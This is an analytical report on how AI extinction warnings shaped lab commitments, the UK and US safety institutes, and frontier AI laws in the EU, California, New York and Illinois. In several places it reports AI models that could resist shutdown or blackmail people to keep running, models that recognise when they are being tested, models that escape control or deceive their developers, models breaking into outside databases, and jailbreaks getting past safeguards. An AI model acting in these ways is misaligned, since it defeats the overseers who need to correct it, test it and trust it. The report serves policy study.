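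The new conditions still impose some restraint. Anthropic's promise to be as careful as its competitors, provided that all of them are careful, suits a stag hunt, where everyone benefits from restraint if it is mutual. But one reckless competitor would release Anthropic from this promise. Its promise to delay while it has a significant lead is also limited in a market with several close rivals. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen, so it gave up its earlier promise before facing the consequences of keeping it.

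In return, Anthropic promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review some of the reports. These may reveal gaps that would have stayed hidden under the old policy, but Anthropic still decides whether to continue.

### What the founders had already done

Some critics in the AI safety movement think the damage came before any of these promises. They call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and argue that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which several of the founders had helped build at OpenAI, did more to start the race than Anthropic's later caution could undo. In April 2019, a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 won over Bill Gates, who had been the holdout against Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. The founders also published the scaling laws, which showed every competitor that larger models would reliably be better. Their method for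 training AI on human feedback later helped turn language models into useful products. *Core views* defends that work as safety research but concedes that it also has economic value.

Amodei's circle expected someone else to scale up language models soon if they did not. Hao's reporting casts doubt on this. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and after GPT-3 Jeff Dean urged them to pool their computing power for one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request. DeepMind did put more resources into language models after GPT-3, so OpenAI's work sped up at least one rival. But Google had the researchers and the chips and still waited that long, which suggests that OpenAI was less replaceable in 2020 than Amodei's circle assumed.

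The plan to use a lead over other labs for safety work also failed, because OpenAI's leaders opened GPT-3 to customers within months. Amodei could decide how quickly his team built the model, but not how long the company waited to release it.

Another argument for early scaling was that it would reduce a "hardware overhang". If labs wait while chips improve, a later project can suddenly train a far larger model, and society has less time to adjust. Christiano has written that this effect seems real, and that early scaling may have done more good by reducing it than extra safety researchers could have done with more time. The critics answer that demand from AI companies led Nvidia and its suppliers to produce more chips, so early scaling increased the supply of hardware as well as using it.

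People who defend the labs reply that staying out would have left the most capable models to developers who did not care about the risk. They think most useful safety research comes from working closely with current models, so having careful people in charge is worth advanced AI arriving somewhat earlier. One defender accepted that Anthropic's leaders had significantly sped up its arrival. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this kind of safety research can succeed. Some critics think no method could keep an AGI under control permanently, in which case having careful people in the lead would not help.

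The critics' evidence is stronger for GPT-3 than for Anthropic. By the time Anthropic sold a product, ChatGPT had already started the race, and Google and Meta would have joined it anyway. The future founders also did not build GPT-3 alone. Alec Radford had started the GPT series, Ilya Sutskever directed the scaling, and Altman and Brockman supported it for their own reasons. If Amodei had been more cautious, he might have slowed OpenAI down, or OpenAI might have given the job to someone else.

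### Existential risk in a share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, with the listing reportedly scheduled for 16 November, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risk section takes up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages. Anthropic warned that models could "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation. It added that if AI builds its own successors, hidden flaws could pass from one model to the next, and new models could arrive too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly.

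Hindustan Times reported that an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to risks, while SpaceX, which also develops AI through xAI, used about 38 of 277. This suggests that Anthropic went further than most companies, but a prospectus is weak evidence of alarm because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the draft, Anthropic also acknowledged that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can judge their safety.

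*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the public filing, finds the document more reassuring than the headlines suggest. In his view, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. It presents slowing down as something the whole industry must do together, as Amodei did in an essay that September. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if that fails. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

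The founders have some protection from shareholders who might object to a long pause. Together they control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. But since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay even if business is poor. A long pause would therefore threaten the company's survival.

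### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and that June founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He had written OpenAI's 2017 list of what it needed to build safe AGI, and had later helped lead its research on controlling superintelligence. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that products and sales targets could not distract it. It also said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

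A company that plans to release only one product avoids the pressure that customers put on Anthropic, but not the pressure from rivals. It has little to offer investors if another lab builds superintelligence first.

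## The 2023 extinction warnings and the AI safety institutes

Before 2023, mostly researchers, founders and investors acted on warnings about AI. Governments began to act after OpenAI released ChatGPT and some of the field's best-known scientists said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. The most prominent of these warnings came only six months after ChatGPT's release, so a government that set up a safety institute in 2023 could have been responding to either.

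### Ten weeks of warnings

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, eight days earlier. If the labs would not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. OpenAI had recently written that developers might "at some point" need independent reviews before training new systems, and limits on how fast they increased their computing power, and the institute said these were needed now.

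More than 31,000 people eventually signed. According to The Decoder, the first signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Gary Marcus, three DeepMind researchers, and the leading AI professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories thought AI was dangerous and advancing quickly, but denied that it was inevitable. They cited human cloning and heritable changes to human genes as technologies that society had held back. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but did not explain how verification would work.

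Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reports that he feared misuse of AI and wanted researchers to slow down until they understood the risks better. Hinton, whose students' work had set off the hiring race of 2012, told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the normal excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," which is the replaceability argument. He gave up his job to speak freely, which makes his warning more credible than a signature on a public statement, although at 75 he had less to lose than a younger researcher.

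On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

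This statement only warned of the danger. It gave no date and asked no one to act, so the heads of three competing labs could sign it without changing their plans. None of the three had signed the letter asking them to pause.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is more reasonable for the lab heads, since a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons advertises how powerful the product is. Even so, Altman and Amodei had both discussed the danger years before they had products. Hinton had just left the industry, and many other signatories, including scholars of pandemics and climate change, had no AI to sell.

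### No lab paused, and Musk started another

The pause letter was addressed first to the labs, and none of them paused. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter, and OpenAI kept improving GPT-4. That month, Google merged its AI labs and Anthropic sought funding for a much stronger model.

Musk had already founded a new AI company when he signed the letter. Nevada records show that X.AI Corp. was incorporated on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, with Musk as its only listed director. In mid-April he told Fox News he would build an AI called "TruthGPT". He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy people, because it would find them interesting. He announced xAI on 12 July and said that month that he would pause advanced AI if he could,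 but that a pause did not seem realistic.

The pause Musk had endorsed would barely have affected xAI. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no model yet. A six-month pause would have ended before xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in early November, and Grok was still weaker than GPT-4 in the company's own tests. But Musk's rivals would have lost half a year. He had been calling for oversight of AI since 2014 and may have been sincere, but his signature is poor evidence that the warning made him more cautious.

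In July, Musk gave the same reasoning as OpenAI's founders had in 2015, that nobody could stop AI and so someone better should build it. The warnings explain his decision in 2023 less well than the founding of OpenAI. By then he had quarrelled with OpenAI over control, and ChatGPT had shown that such products had a large market, so he had strong reasons to start an AI company even if he thought AI was harmless.

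### Britain's money came before its fear

The British government had decided to spend money on AI before any of these warnings. It announced a taskforce on 13 March, in a review of defence and foreign policy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, justified the money mainly by economic growth. It mentioned ChatGPT, cited research suggesting that such systems could triple national productivity growth, and promised "sovereign" capabilities for public services. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and public-sector AI, with the first pilots due within six months.

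Ministers also wanted Britain to set an example on AI safety, but they mostly discussed safety as a way to win public trust and encourage people to use AI, and did not mention extinction. The government would probably have set up this taskforce in response to ChatGPT alone.

Eight weeks later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, put safety research first for the same £100 million and included plans for a global summit on AI safety that autumn. Hogarth, the new chair, was a technology investor who had called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in a widely read *Financial Times* essay in April. He agreed to measures such as selling his holdings in companies that built foundation models. By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with Bengio as an adviser.

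### What the prime minister heard

Between those two announcements, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, from two people who knew what happened at the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also persuaded all three to let the taskforce test their models before release.

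The detail about the declaration is puzzling because the Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement until six days later. The lab heads had probably signed in advance, since the centre verified signatures individually, and Sunak may have heard about it early. TIME's sources may also have merged two conversations. The joint statement, published on the day of the meeting, is still good evidence that the lab heads discussed existential threats with him in person.

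Sunak also had other sources of advice. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring, according to a TIME profile. It is therefore impossible to say how much the public statement added to what Sunak was hearing privately.

The clearest link between the warnings and a decision is in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given on 26 October. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full. He said the public need not lose sleep over the danger and that some experts thought it would never arise. But he argued that when so many of the biggest developers were warning of it, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced that Britain would establish the world's first AI Safety Institute.

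The warnings explain the change of emphasis better than ChatGPT does, because ministers already knew about ChatGPT in April and still planned to spend the money on adoption. Sunak may have quoted the warnings to justify something he already wanted to do. He also told his audience that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and that reason may have been enough for him. Without the warnings, Britain would probably still have tested whether AI could help with weapons and cyber-attacks, since its intelligence agencies were studying those dangers. But a prime minister would have been much less likely to hold a summit partly about losing control of superintelligence.

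Despite the warnings, he did not restrict the labs. He said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because it wanted to encourage innovation and could not yet write sensible laws for something it did not understand. In the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and a further £100 million to speed up the use of AI in treating diseases. The government was therefore paying both to examine the technology and to advance it.

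### The Bletchley summit

Sunak held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that he wanted attending countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

He largely succeeded. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration does not use the word "extinction" and sets no limit on what anyone can build. Like the one-sentence statement in May, it was easier to agree to because it committed nobody to slow down.

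The more practical result came on the second day, when governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing and Sunak launched the institute. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to prevent surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first job was to prepare to test the powerful models that companies expected to release the following year. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, explained that companies could not do all of this testing themselves because tests for national security threats need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

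### Tests without the power to stop a release

The labs' promise of "early or priority access" was vague. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them could use to run a copy. The labs refused. The government soon found it could do the tests it wanted by chatting with the models, and officials privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake. They believed they had to stay on good terms with the companies, because the institute depended on access that the companies could withdraw.

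A lab could still watch the tests on its own computers and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the labs agreed not to log the institute's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers asked it about a harmless virus that required the same skills.

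By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that such tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out. The test of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks. In joint tests of a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

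Anthropic released that version of Claude anyway. The finding was not a strong reason to hold it back, since testers could also break the safeguards on rival models. The company may have made smaller changes in response, but outsiders usually cannot tell, because the institute often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. This makes its effect on the labs much harder to judge than its technical skill, which was good enough to attract researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

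The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, with about a tenth of the British institute's budget, during the Bletchley summit. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models. That October, President Joe Biden's administration told it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how several countries' institutes formed an international network in 2024 to share resources and test models together. The network could spread good testing methods, but none of these arrangements gave its members authority over a company that refused to cooperate.

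### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

Some critics thought the warnings had drawn governments' attention to the wrong problem. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts had criticized Rishi Sunak for focusing on speculative catastrophes over the harm AI was already doing. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko cautioned that extrapolation is very inexact. His point applies to forecasts of extinction, which depend on guesses about systems that nobody has built.

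The pause letter's first reference is to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, including harms such as bias. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected that the letter's talk of powerful future minds distracted from what companies were already doing to workers and the public.

But many of the measures requested in the Future of Life Institute's letter would also help with present harms, including independent audits, legal liability for damage caused by AI, and watermarks to identify machine-made content. Clifford told a UK parliamentary committee that British officials counted bias, discrimination, election interference and misinformation as parts of safety. Sunak had included bias and misinformation in the AI Safety Institute's remit, alongside the most extreme risks.

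The critics' claim about resources is more persuasive. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, accepts that long-term risks matter but opposes making AGI the sole focus. It argued in 2025 that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, while effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money. Experiments have since found little sign that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms, but officials and donors have limited budgets and may behave differently.

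In February 2025 the British government dropped part of its AI Safety Institute's work on present harms, saying the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers cited crime and national security rather than extinction, so the change is weak evidence that the 2023 warnings had displaced work on bias.

### The institutes since 2025

The name change was part of a wider shift. Opinio Juris describes Britain as moving away from AI safety and towards the priorities of Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency in January 2025. Britain and the United States both refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in early 2025. The United States renamed its own institute that June and again in 2026.

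| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name in 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Annual funding | £66 million | $10 million |
| Director | Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister | No permanent director |

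The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has kept much of its original purpose. It employs more than 100 technical staff and still tests leading models before release. It studies whether AI systems could copy themselves, evade human control or do AI research without people, which are close to the dangers the 2023 signatories had in mind. Hogarth is still its chair. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

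The American centre is in much worse condition. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, describes a tiny body that has lost staff and stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its AI safety reports. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, yet the government left the post of director empty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators mitigate risk while labs race.

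OpenAI's request is less of a sacrifice than it may appear, because the centre cannot forbid a release. A company can also benefit from a respected government tester, whose approval reassures customers. But a lab that wanted only to avoid scrutiny would have had no reason to complain.

Some of the centre's work continues through a private partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that Scale AI, a data company, developed with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Although Scale published this finding, it also does business with AI developers, so it cannot fully replace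 an independent public examiner.

The White House has taken a closer interest in the centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The critics' concern is harder to dismiss while the centre publishes nothing that outsiders could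 check.

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers argued that the country would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks. The announcement followed months of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and came two days after organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Sunak had to justify the institute in 2023 mainly by citing dangers that experts predicted, but by 2026 his successors could cite damage that AI systems had already done.

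## Warnings written into law: the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if its developer agrees. Between 2023 and 2026, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois placed legal duties on frontier labs. They were concerned about some of the same disasters as the 2023 signatories, but none of their laws limits how fast a lab may develop AI, and only the European Union's lets an authority take a dangerous model off the market.

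### The European Union's rules for "systemic risk"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use and set strict rules for uses such as hiring and policing, but it had no rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for thousands of tasks. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, began lobbying that year for the Act to cover these models. Member states included general-purpose AI in their draft of December 2022, and they had written most of that draft before ChatGPT came out.

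In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament working on the Act responded to the pause letter. They thought parts of it were alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention. Parliament's draft that June placed duties on the developers of all "foundation models". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament.

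The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. They agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention cyberattacks, easier access to biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over AI that does not follow human intentions. The drafters attributed these concerns to "international approaches" and named no expert or letter.

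The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that they should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. On 24 May 2023, the day he discussed existential threats with Rishi Sunak, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days. The most serious opposition came that November from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had lobbied against binding rules, and a former French digital minister was advising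 Mistral.

The negotiators kept the duties binding but let companies show compliance by following a code of practice. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with a safety and security chapter that covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

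The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to judge by their results.

The European Union would probably have regulated general-purpose models because of ChatGPT alone, since member states had started work on this before the warnings of 2023. The heavier duties are harder to explain without those warnings, because a legislature worried only about bias, copyright or false information would have had little reason to write about models that copy themselves.

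### SB 1047 and the loss of control

California's legislature accepted the danger in principle years before trying to regulate it. In 2018 it endorsed the Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and others had drawn up the year before. When the state Senate Judiciary Committee analysed SB 1047 in 2024, it emphasised the principle that AI's risks could be "catastrophic or existential".

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February. His office listed three "sponsors", which in California are outside groups that help to write and promote a bill. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation that had issued the extinction statement.

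In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier labs warned in a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that losing control of autonomous AI could end in human extinction. Later that month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 with this letter. The committee also quoted the extinction statement and much of the pause letter, and called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" of the danger.

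Wiener and his colleagues had to turn the scenario into terms a court could apply. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed defined one kind of "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight. The model's conduct also had to be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other critical harms involved weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill for those reasons without believing that an AI might "wake up" and kill everyone.

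The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, roughly ten times as many as any model of the time, and cost over $100 million in computing power. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut down every copy it controlled and a written policy on when it would do so. If the model acted on its own in a way that made a critical harm more likely, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general. The developer could not have released the model or used it commercially while it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

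The shutdown duty drew some of the sharpest objections. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could not publish their models openly if they had to be able to shut down copies run by other people. The Assembly committee responded by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls. That was a reasonable concession to open-source developers, but it excluded the worst form of the scenario, in which a model escapes and runs on someone else's computers. The developer would have had to report the escape, but would not have been required to have a way to stop the escaped copy.

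Before the final votes, legislators also weakened the bill by replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and by dropping a proposed state division to oversee developers. The Chamber had also complained, in CalChamber (2024), that penalties could reach "many millions". Earlier versions based penalties on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, while the final bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train it.

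OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk said California should probably pass it. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some whose employers opposed the bill, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

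The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, while smaller models might be just as dangerous, Kiowa County Press reported. He also worried that it could hold back innovation.

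Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was reasonable, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics' fear that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. But this objection cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law that used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and placed its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He accepted this focus on the largest developers in a law that, unlike the vetoed bill, did not prohibit them from releasing any model.

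### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, was one of the reviewers of the group's draft report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design and disclose their own safeguards and outsiders would check them. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, along these lines, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

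SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but how much a developer must do about that risk has changed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the disaster | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Shutting a model down | The developer must be able to | No such duty |
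| A model too dangerous to release | Banned from release | No ban, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| A model acts on its own | Report within 72 hours if this makes a critical harm more likely | Report within 15 days if loss of control kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
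| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A July 2025 draft would still have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Even that would have been far weaker than requiring them to build a way to do so.

Ziosi and colleagues point out in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that since SB 53 passed, models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. SB 1047 would probably have required a developer to report a model that did this without instructions, but SB 53's narrower rule may not if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. Even when a developer files a report, the public may not learn of it, because reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright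 Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state will publish anonymous summaries starting in 2027.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). SB 1047 would have protected even contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic AI risks.

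Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company preferred federal rules but said AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European code as already complying with California's rules. This would have saved OpenAI paperwork but also meant accepting duties it had tried to avoid in Europe.

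In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI. From 2029 anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state and be independent of the company they audit. Auditors can also apply for a higher, government-approved status. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry should not "grade its own homework". Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce the lab's legal liability, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

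Nine days later Newsom issued an order that brought forward some of the deadlines. It also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier labs and of a "kill switch" that the government would verify. These measures would be at least as demanding as the shutdown duty in a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and lowered the highest penalty to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The New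 Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that New York shares California's concern about a model that evades its developer's control.

A company's public support for a law does not fully show what its leaders want. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote it.

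Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It defines a large frontier developer by the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that both safety advocates and industry supported the bill. From January 2027, developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. From January 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must publish a summary of each audit and give the state the full report.

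Illinois is the first state to require such audits. An auditor can find that a lab has broken its own safety rules, which a government may never discover from the lab's published account alone. But the audits test whether a lab has followed its own rules, so a lab with weak rules could pass easily.

### How much mitigation the laws buy

American penalties are small for the companies concerned. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European Union could fine the same lab up to $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have brought a $100 million penalty, though only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

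California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework, which let outsiders compare it with the company's conduct. The law's supporters hope disclosure will work this way.

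No lab appears to have said publicly that it delayed, changed or cancelled a release because of any of these laws, though a company might have added a safeguard on legal advice without announcing it. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. The law allows a large developer to weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

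Supporters of disclosure think this flexibility is an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right way to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the state can later write rules for dangers that have appeared. Waiting works for harms that first appear on a small scale, but it is a poor defence against a catastrophe that isn't preceded by a survivable accident, which is what many of the original warnings described.

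Ziosi and colleagues also want the law to produce evidence for better policies. They think California needs stronger testing, fuller incident reports and a way to address AI that automates its own development. On this view, SB 53 has done little to mitigate risk so far, but it may make a stronger law easier to write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs that several governments agree on requiring published safety frameworks, so a better design in one state could spread.

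### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that some sceptics think warnings of doom lead to rules that favour technology giants over smaller rivals. A large company can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. TVW also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that centralised control of AI is a bigger danger than an AI takeover.

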